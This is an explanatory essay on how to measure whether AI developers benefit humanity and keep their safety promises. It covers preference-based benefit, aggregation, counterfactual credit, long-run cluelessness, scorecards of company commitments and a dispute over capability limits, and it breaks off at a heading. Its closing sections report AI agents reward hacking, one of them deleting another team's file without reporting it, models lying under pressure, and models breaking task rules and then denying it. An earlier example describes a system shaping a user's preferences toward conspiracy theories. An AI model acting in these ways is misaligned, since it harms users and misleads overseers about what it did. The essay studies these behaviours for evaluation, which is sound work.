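Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a definition of beneficial AI that seems to avoid the choice. A machine is beneficial to the extent that what it does "can be expected to achieve our objectives" (BBC Science Focus, *How to make AI that works, for us*). In the standard approach to AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this a mistake because people are very unlikely to specify what they want completely and correctly. He would have the machine start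 out uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from what people do.

The definition has two advantages for measurement. A developer doesn't have to decide what is good for people, because people's own objectives set the standard. And since the test is what the machine's actions "can be expected" to achieve, a system could pass it even if bad luck spoiled the result. OpenAI's promise to "ensure" a good outcome is stricter. But Russell still relies on something close to a desire theory of well-being, since the first of his three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is that the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.

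The main objection is that preferences change, and that an AI system can change them. Russell himself asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035, and warns that it might gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. An AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want them, and would rate the first exposure at −100. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and each later one adds 100. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy on this measure is always to convert him. A company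 measuring benefit by user satisfaction would record low satisfaction at first and high satisfaction from then on.

Judging everything by the preferences people started with doesn't fix this either, as Carroll and colleagues show. A therapy chatbot trained on its client's initial preferences might encourage his unhealthy patterns of thought, because he endorsed them when treatment began. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count, and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would have the AI do nothing in many settings.

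This doesn't make Russell's definition useless. People often change each other's preferences without doing anything wrong, as when a teacher gives a child a taste for chess. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes from manipulation, and draws attention to people's preferences about how their own preferences should change. Carroll and colleagues also point out that humans manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem. A measurer could ask people which changes in themselves they would welcome before they start using a product, ask again months later, and compare them with people who never used it. Satisfaction scores from long-standing users alone would not show what happened to Bob.

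### Who gains, and how to add it up

A promise to benefit "humanity" does not cover animals or AI systems, although *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that it is reasonable to assign significant probability to some of today's AI systems having well-being. A developer could therefore keep the promise while harming something else that matters morally.

People can have access to a product without benefiting from it. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. They define this benefit as goods or services that a person is actually in a position to experience, not merely an opportunity to benefit. A free chatbot doesn't directly benefit the two billion people who lack internet access, but they might still benefit through a clinic that uses it or a share of the profits.

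Two people who agree on the facts about two plans for a community can still disagree about which plan is more beneficial if they add up the gains and losses differently.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 10 people gain 50 units each; 90 people lose 1 each | All 100 people gain 3 units each |
| Total | 500 − 90 = 410 | 300 |
| Median person | −1 | +3 |
| Worst individual result | −1 | +3 |
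| Number who gain | 10 | 100 |

Plan A wins on the total, so an act-utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one that maximises overall well-being, would choose it. Plan B wins on the median, the result for the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by result. It also wins under a rule that nobody may lose. Between these positions, a measurer could give losses extra weight. If one unit lost counts as much as *k* units gained, A scores 500 − 90*k*, which falls below B's 300 once *k* exceeds about 2.2. Someone who thinks a loss is three times as bad as an equal gain is good should therefore prefer B.

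The table doesn't show who the people are. If the ten are dying patients and the other ninety each pay slightly more for electricity, A looks like the better plan, and anyone who gives priority to the worst off will probably choose it. If the ten are already rich, A looks much worse, even with the same numbers. The comparison also depends on how we measure benefit. Economists often measure the strength of preferences in money, so a subscriber who would pay $200 a month for a model counts for a hundred times as much as a farmer who could pay $2, even if the model does more for the farmer.

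Plan A also creates enough to compensate the losers. If each winner hands over 36 units, the 360 collected gives each of the ninety losers 4. The losers end up at +3, exactly as under B, while the winners keep 14 each. This works only if the units can be transferred, which is true of money but not of years of healthy life. The compensation also has to take place. If a company could have compensated the losers but didn't, they are still at −1, as under plan A.

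Plan A leaves 90% of people worse off, so it would be odd to say that it "benefits all of humanity", as OpenAI's mission requires. A total by itself therefore cannot show that OpenAI has succeeded. Requiring that nobody lose is too strict, since OpenAI would then fail if one translator lost her job. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer a reading between the two, on which everyone is owed something significant but some may be owed more. A measurer using this reading would check whether each large group gains from a developer's work as a whole, after any transfers actually made, and publish the figures for each group next to the total. Google DeepMind's promise to "benefit humanity" is looser, so plan A would be easier to defend under it.

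### What a rival would have done

Benefit is always measured against a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the company, product or promise being judged. Suppose Firm A releases a model that gives its users 100 units of benefit a month, or 2,400 over two years. Without A, a rival would have released a model 90% as good six months later, producing 18 × 90 = 1,620 units over the same two years. A is responsible for all 2,400 units if the comparison is with a world without such models, but for only 780, or about a third, if it is with what would have happened without A.

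Obstetric forceps are a historical example, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use them to make a different point about sharing technology. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1723 Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, publicly demonstrated a similar instrument he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice. If the Chamberlens had published at once, they could have claimed credit for perhaps a century of safer births, but not for all the births since Palfijn's demonstration. Because they kept forceps secret, they helped almost no one but their own patients.

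If a rival is close behind, a leading developer mostly makes AI's benefits arrive sooner. Russell estimates that raising everyone on Earth to a respectable rich-country living standard would add $674 trillion of income every year, with a present value of $13.5 quadrillion at a 5% annual discount rate. A company that made this happen one year sooner would add about $640 trillion, slightly under 5% of the total. This assumes that arriving sooner makes nothing else worse. If hurrying raised the chance of a catastrophe even slightly, that could cancel the gain.

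Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and the company's own earlier actions may have changed it. Firm A's rival might have been only six months behind because A's earlier releases had started a race. The comparison also has to apply to harms as well as benefits. A developer that excuses a dangerous release by saying that someone else would have released the same thing can't claim the full benefit of its cancer research, since someone else might have done that too.

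Counterfactual credit also doesn't always add up to the total benefit. If two firms release identical models on the same day, and either would have served everyone, neither firm made a difference on its own, though together they produced the entire benefit. The Shapley value, one remedy from game theory, averages what each firm adds over every order in which they might have arrived. Whichever firm comes first adds 100% and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. This is a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't measure what the world would lose if one firm closed, which probably matters more to someone deciding whether a company deserves its tax exemption or special legal form.

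The right comparison also depends on what the developer promised. OpenAI promised to ensure that AGI goes well whoever builds it, so the benefits of its own products are only part of what needs to be measured. The larger part is how much OpenAI changes the chance that AGI goes well, including by influencing competitors, and this is far harder to estimate.

### Long-term benefit and cluelessness

Anthropic's charter refers to the long-term benefit of humanity. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are hopelessly ignorant of nearly all the long-run consequences of anything we do, and that theories which judge actions by their consequences therefore can't guide us. Greaves illustrates the worry in *Cluelessness* with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Stopping delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay changes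 which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who lives a different life and has different descendants. The effects on all those lives are far larger than the benefit of helping one person cross safely.

The effects of an act don't die away, because the number of people whose identities change grows with each generation. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects can't be expected to cancel out either. If each effect independently adds or subtracts one unit, the typical size of the net result grows with the square root of the number of effects, so a hundred times as many effects make it about ten times as large. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

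Greaves replies to Lenman that we can still compare what we should expect from each act. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which refusing to help does. We should give the two stories equal probability, so they cancel in our expectations even though they won't in fact. Lenman rejects the principle behind this, that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence favouring any of them. Applied carelessly, the principle leads to contradictions. For example, an unseen book has a one-in-two chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a one-in-ten chance if the options are red and nine other colours. Greaves thinks that some restricted version must be right, since we rely on one whenever we learn from a medical trial. *Consequentialism and the Principle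 of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that without it we would have to give up practical rationality altogether. *Clues for consequentialists* makes a more statistical argument, that we can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences.

These replies work for choices like whether to launch a model on Tuesday or Wednesday, but not for what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where there are serious reasons to think an action's long-run effects will be good, serious reasons to think they will be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also affects population size for generations, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether that population effect is good.

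Whether a safety-minded company should build frontier AI looks like a case of the same kind. Its work might improve safety research and set an example for rivals, but it might also speed up a race and concentrate power. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. Suppose informed people's estimates of the chance that the company improves the long-run future range from 40% to 60%. Suppose also that there are 1,000 units to gain if it does and 1,000 to lose if it doesn't, and that its products bring 10 units of benefit in the near term. The expected value is −190 at 40% and +210 at 60%, and the near-term benefit barely affects either figure.

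A sceptic would tell each of us to settle on a single probability and act on it, a view Greaves thinks may turn out to be correct. People would then disagree about the company, but none of them would be clueless. Others would keep the whole range of probabilities and permit any option unless some alternative is better under every one of them. In the example, that permits both running the company and closing it. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that this rule is plausible and in tension with many of the rankings of good causes that effective altruists have proposed.

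Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop a third response, setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding on the rest. The decision would then rest on the 10 units of near-term benefit. The main objection is that the method can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues offer a way to stop such circles from being exploited, and accept that their approach favours near-term aims over long-term ones.

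That would fit poorly with Anthropic's charter, and also with Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, who argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future. They hold that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. A measurer who used Russell's 5% discount rate would unknowingly take the opposite view, because $100 of benefit a century from now would count for 76 cents today. Discounting money can be sensible, since people can invest it and may be richer later, but discounting well-being would mean that a child's pain mattered less because she was born later.

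Nobody can score Anthropic on its long-term benefit in time to act on the result. A scorer can check whether the company follows practices that tend to turn out well, such as avoiding irreversible steps and testing for catastrophic dangers before release. A catastrophe that killed much of humanity would count as a failure on almost any theory of benefit. The scorer can also ask the company to write down now what evidence would convince it that its work was making the long-run future worse. If the company defends a present harm by appealing to benefits a century away, the scorer should ask for the probabilities behind the claim, and how far they would have to change before the benefits no longer justified the harm.

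## Scoring a company against its promises

Many of a developer's narrower promises concern things it should already have done, so they can be judged now. Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to check such promises. They looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had kept the eight commitments it had made to the White House by July 2024.

### From eight commitments to 480 scores

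The White House text sets no pass mark, so Wang and colleagues used passages from it to split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to publish reports on models became seven indicators, and the commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws became two.

The promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harm to users, needed the most interpretation. A company got the point only if it explicitly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed, on the evidence that they had built trust and safety assessments into their pre-launch checks and authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team it had created four years earlier, but it got zero because the scorers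 found no clear evidence that the company empowered its trust and safety staff.

This rule is sensible, but a stricter scorer might have asked whether the team had ever delayed a launch, which is closer to what most people mean by having power. Fewer companies would have passed for the same conduct.

The researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks up to 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They counted only a company's own publications, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers then independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators (480 pairs), giving a source and a quotation for each score. Where the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled on a final score. The general approach came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers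 on what they disclose.

### What the companies scored

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than a year before it.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
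|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated pictures and sound | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share safety information | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Even OpenAI lost points for not reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. A company earns a point for doing something it promised to do, whether or not the promise was the reason. Many companies would have published their models' capabilities anyway, since doing so is good advertising.

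Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The study gives two average scores for protecting weights, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores in its text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and Amazon and Google earned one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48. The average reaches 22.9%, or 11 points, only if Palantir earned all three, but the text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored nothing. Removing those three points also lowers the overall average from 53.3% to 52.7%. The abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 gives 52%.

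Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, scored 74.4% on average, compared with 40.7% for everyone else. This gap does not by itself show that membership helps companies keep promises, partly because the scorers counted membership as evidence for two indicators about sharing information. Without those indicators, members average 72.6% and the rest 42.1%, so the gap shrinks only from 33.8 points to 30.5.

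Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September (69.0% versus 44.6%). But the July group consists of the forum's six members plus Inflection, so this is nearly the same comparison as the one between members and non-members. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business fitted the commitments better. That seems more likely than an effect of membership, since the members include the leading developers of large models, and the White House wrote the commitments with such models in mind.

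### How far the scorers agreed

Before their discussions, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. This sounds high, but two people tossing coins would agree on about half of all yes-or-no questions. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the scorers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

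If chance agreement was 50%, kappa was (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.51, which researchers usually call moderate. Wang and colleagues describe the raw 75.6% as "substantial agreement", but on the usual scale for kappa, "substantial" starts at 0.61.

The 50% figure for chance agreement is an assumption, because the actual figure depends on how often each scorer says yes. If both said yes 53% of the time, as in the final scores, they would agree by chance on 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 of the pairs, or about 50%. If both said yes 70% of the time, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa only 0.42.

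The scorers disagreed on 117 pairs, about seven per company. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a company's score could easily have moved by several points if different people had settled the disputes. Google and Microsoft are one indicator apart, so their order means little, but careful scorers would be very unlikely to reverse OpenAI and Apple, which are 21 apart. The final scores are probably more reliable than the first ones because the team discussed every disagreement and refined its rules as it went. A fair test of the finished rules would need two scorers who hadn't helped write them.

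The order of Google and Microsoft also depends on how the indicators are weighted. Counting all 30 equally gives the seven on public reporting more than three times the influence of the two on rewarding outsiders. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, Microsoft overtakes Google, 74% to 72%. Nothing in the White House text supports one method over the other.

### How the scores can mislead

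The best result in the table, 92% for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, is partly an artefact of the scoring. Only eight of the 16 companies made models that produce pictures or sound, and the scorers gave the others the points because they had nothing to label.

Inflection, which made a chatbot, got 11 points out of 30 (36.7%), but four of those were default points for items that didn't apply to it. Without those four items, it would have 7 out of 26 (26.9%). Adobe also got 11 out of 30, but it makes image models and had built a system for attaching a record of origin to pictures and a tool for checking those records. The published scores therefore put Adobe, which did this work, level with Inflection, which had none to do. Default points make less difference to a high score. Without the same four items, Anthropic's score would fall from 24 out of 30 (80.0%) to 20 out of 26 (76.9%).

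Failing Inflection on the four items would be unfair, because a company that doesn't make pictures can't break a promise to label them. Leaving out items that don't apply is the better rule, as long as the scorer publishes how many remain. The study also treated such items inconsistently. According to the study, the commitment on protecting weights makes little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models, but no company got a default pass for it in the scores behind the 17% figure.

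A company that published no evidence of keeping a promise scored zero, even if it had kept the promise in private. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence. This scoring rule matters most for security, where a full description of the defences could help a thief. A company could also lose a point over small differences in wording. Anthropic described its tools for managing access but did not explicitly say that they restricted access to model weights, so it failed that indicator. Adobe reported that it tested its Firefly image models by attacking them, but failed because it was unclear which risks the tests covered.

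Wang and colleagues defend the rule by pointing out that the promises were public and that the companies say they support transparency. They add that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. This is a good argument for asking companies to publish more, but it doesn't make a zero evidence of a broken promise. A scorer could instead record one of three results: evidence that the company kept the promise, evidence that it broke it, or no evidence. Many of the study's zeros would move to the third group, which would show readers how little outsiders knew.

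A score can instead be too high when a company does one thing that fits a promise and another that works against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The scorers deducted nothing for the end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms, which prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Encryption also protects people's privacy, including children's, so it isn't obvious that Meta should have lost the point. But a reader who sees a "yes" for child protection would not know that the score was debatable.

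The scorers applied stricter standards than the companies did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share safety information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but the scorers required it to share more than what was already public. Salesforce cited its scheme for paying people who find security flaws but didn't specify that this covered its AI systems. The scorers didn't award the point for either claim. Anthropic had published a page listing what it had done to meet each of its commitments. The researchers recommended the page as an example to follow, but didn't treat it as proof.

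### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of fixed yes-or-no rules. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using public documents, safety benchmark results, and a survey of the companies on matters such as whistleblower protection. It organised this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A to F in each area. The experts chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

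The overall results and those for three of the six areas come from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for keeping very advanced AI under control.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
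| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Four companies appear in both exercises, and OpenAI and Anthropic swap places at the top. Both rankings could be right. The White House study checked for evidence that a company had done what it promised in 2023, while the index rates how good its safety practices were in 2026. A weak safety test and an excellent one could earn the same point in the study, but the index's panel can tell them apart. The cut-off dates were also 17 months apart, a long time in this industry.

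The panel can also consider conduct that undercuts a policy. Its reviewers found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They criticised Anthropic's military work, which none of the 30 White House indicators covers. They also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Wang and colleagues could not have recorded such a retreat, because the eight commitments don't include a pause.

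This flexibility makes the grades harder to check. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. Seven Cs average 2.0, and so do three Bs, a C and three Ds, but readers should have much more confidence in the first result. Since the reviewers chose their own weights, two of them could also give the same grade for different reasons.

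A small difference in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the value of a C+. If the overall score is a simple average of 42 grades, from seven reviewers in six areas, raising about three of them by one step would have kept OpenAI at C+. The gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is over 30 times as large as OpenAI's shortfall, so raising a few grades could not close it.

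The panel's outlook may also affect the results. Russell said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", and another reviewer, David Krueger, called the lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". People who hold these views will probably grade every company severely, which affects whether the best one gets a C+ or a B more than which one comes first. The institute also notes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. That difference matters when judging whether a company keeps its word, though it might not matter to someone choosing a supplier.

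### A promise with its own test

If a company includes in a promise the test for whether it was kept, scorers don't have to interpret the promise later. Anthropic (2026) does this for some goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety work with target dates. The company introduced the roadmap in February 2026 with its rewritten safety framework.

One goal concerned the filters that stop people from using Claude to help make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways past these filters. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals it has finished or changed, the company promised on 19 February that by 1 January 2027 it would build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all those outsiders together. It said it would judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate"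 than theirs.

Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the human participants in reward schemes the company had run between 20 April and 11 September. Both worked on the same eight questions against three generations of filters, which gave 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in one. It took one to two days, while the humans took weeks or months. Anthropic announced on 19 October that it had met the goal, and gave 6 October as the completion date.

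This is much easier to score than a promise to empower a team, because Anthropic named an opponent and a date in advance, and its system could have lost. But the promise mentioned chemical as well as biological weapons, while the reported comparison covered only filters for biological weapons. The system was also compared with the best entry on each question, rather than with all the entries combined. If the participants had found ten different holes in a filter, and the system had found one more serious than any of them, it would have won while missing most of the holes. Anthropic has promised a fuller account, which may settle this. Anthropic also chose the questions, ran the comparison and declared the result, so outsiders have to take its word for all three.

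The other goals in the archive show why a scorer shouldn't judge a company by its clearest success. Claude's Constitution, in the last row of the table, is Anthropic's public description of how it wants Claude to behave.

| Goal | Target set in 2026 | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | Match the outside participants by 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October |
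| Rules for keeping customers' data | Internal report by 1 April, then a new goal or an announcement that there would be none | Report finished 29 March; in May, decided against a new goal |
| Trial of extreme security measures, first phase | List of components and costs by 15 May | Deadline moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved", with less work on physical security than planned |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Regular checks on training data and wider tests of Claude's behaviour by 1 October | Retired 19 October; some testing less extensive than intended, and checks on training data no longer routine |

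Anthropic did what it had promised on customers' data. It met the revised deadline for the security trial but had abandoned the original one. It kept much of the promise about the Constitution but stopped the routine checks on training data, explaining that they had found nothing its other reviews had missed. An outside scorer would still have to record that promise as partly unmet. Anthropic does not call any goal missed in the 12 updates it posted up to 19 October, but it keeps the old wording and dates online, so anyone can compare its promises with what it did.

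The penalty for failure is mild. GovAI reports that Anthropic described the goals as "ambitious but achievable" and said that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticizes the rewritten framework as a whole more harshly, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe and then judges the argument itself. A company can always convince itself if it wants to badly enough. The criticism applies less to the jailbreak goal, because it is harder for a company to persuade itself about 24 comparisons with human entries than about an essay on safety, but it does apply to the final judgement that the findings were more substantial "in aggregate".

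### A dispute over the yardstick

A number in a promise helps only if it measures the right thing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He proposed using it for what may become the industry's most important promise, a limit on how capable AI systems are allowed to become before safety work catches up.

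A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the fragment that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Both fall as predictions improve. OpenAI's loss on a private test fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability the models gave the right fragment rose from 37% to 47%, and perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

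Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He did not specify where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people. They wanted safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

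Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most basic is that developers measure loss after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which trains it further by rewarding good answers. Loss therefore can't reflect what the model learns in the second stage.

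Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models show how much this can matter. They appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

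If developers had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which scores 12 points higher on capability. GPT-4o and o1 would have looked identical, although their capability scores are 15.5 points apart. Loss may be reliable, since two engineers who run the same test on the same model should get almost the same figure, but on this evidence it has poor validity as a measure of what a finished model can do.

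Kaplan's other two objections are about how developers would respond to a limit on loss. Developers could change their measured loss by changing how they set up training or format the test. A developer close to the limit might train on less computer code and so do worse on a test made of code. A limit would also encourage developers to work more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned might be the more dangerous path.

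These objections would defeat a limit based only on loss, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements." The two sides agree more than the headlines suggest. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. They still dispute how much weight loss should carry, and a combined measure would bring back the problem of choosing weights.

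A common limit would also need a common scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company may not mean the same as 0.80 at the other, and only the slopes of their curves are comparable. If developers all used one published test instead, they might train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their models would seem better than they are. A test held by someone outside the companies would avoid both problems.

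According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays provides for such a person, though Stanciuc reports that Pachocki wants developers to check each other's safety claims. Rivals would have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they would also share an interest in loose limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports different figures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures, with access comparable to its own risk staff's. It has also set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to publish a proposal on how governments could support such evaluators, including who would pay them.

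## Testing whether AI systems are trustworthy

When a developer calls its AI system trustworthy, anyone with access to the system can test part of that claim. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring how a system handles them. "Trustworthy" here refers to qualities like those in the EU and NIST lists, such as safety and robustness, and not to good will, which no benchmark can detect in a machine.

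### How a test works

Testers choose one component of trustworthiness, such as honesty or robustness (behaving well even when conditions change or someone attacks the system). They then write scenarios in which a system could show that quality or fail to show it. Because a system may respond differently to the same task, they run each scenario several times, score every run, and combine the scores.

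Two early test suites, DecodingTrust (2023) and TrustLLM (2024), covered topics such as fairness, privacy and toxic language, mostly by asking chatbots questions and grading their written answers. Many newer benchmarks test models as agents that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. This matters because a model that can explain privacy law correctly may still email a customer list to a stranger.

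The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass the checks on a task. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

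| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24 (0.2 / 25 = 0.008). A model could score 62.8% in many ways, for example by cheating in about 63% of runs in every scenario, or by cheating every time in 15 scenarios, usually in one more, and never in the other nine. A buyer whose work resembled those nine would want to know which pattern applied, and can partly find out from the results Gray Swan publishes for each environment.

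With only 25 scenarios, small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is also uncertain, so it isn't certain that Opus 5.5 cheats less. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

Honesty is harder to test, because testers have to separate lying from being wrong. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia because it learned that in training is mistaken, but one that knows the answer is Canberra and says Sydney when a fictional employer wants it to is dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this difference. Testers find out what a model believes, put it under pressure to say something else, and check whether it contradicts that belief. The test has more than 1,500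 examples of six kinds, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists. In one kind, the model has already told a falsehood and the testers see whether it doubles down. Most leading models of the time did well on older tests of truthfulness but often lied under this pressure.

More recently, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models are honest about their own conduct. It gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks with rules about what they could do, and all five broke the rules. When testers later questioned the models about this, fewer than half of the answers acknowledged any wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute had records of what each model did, so it didn't have to rely on the models' accounts. But a model that sincerely thought the rules allowed what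 it did would be mistaken rather than dishonest. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to establish what the model believed about the rules, as MASK does for facts.

### Adding up the components

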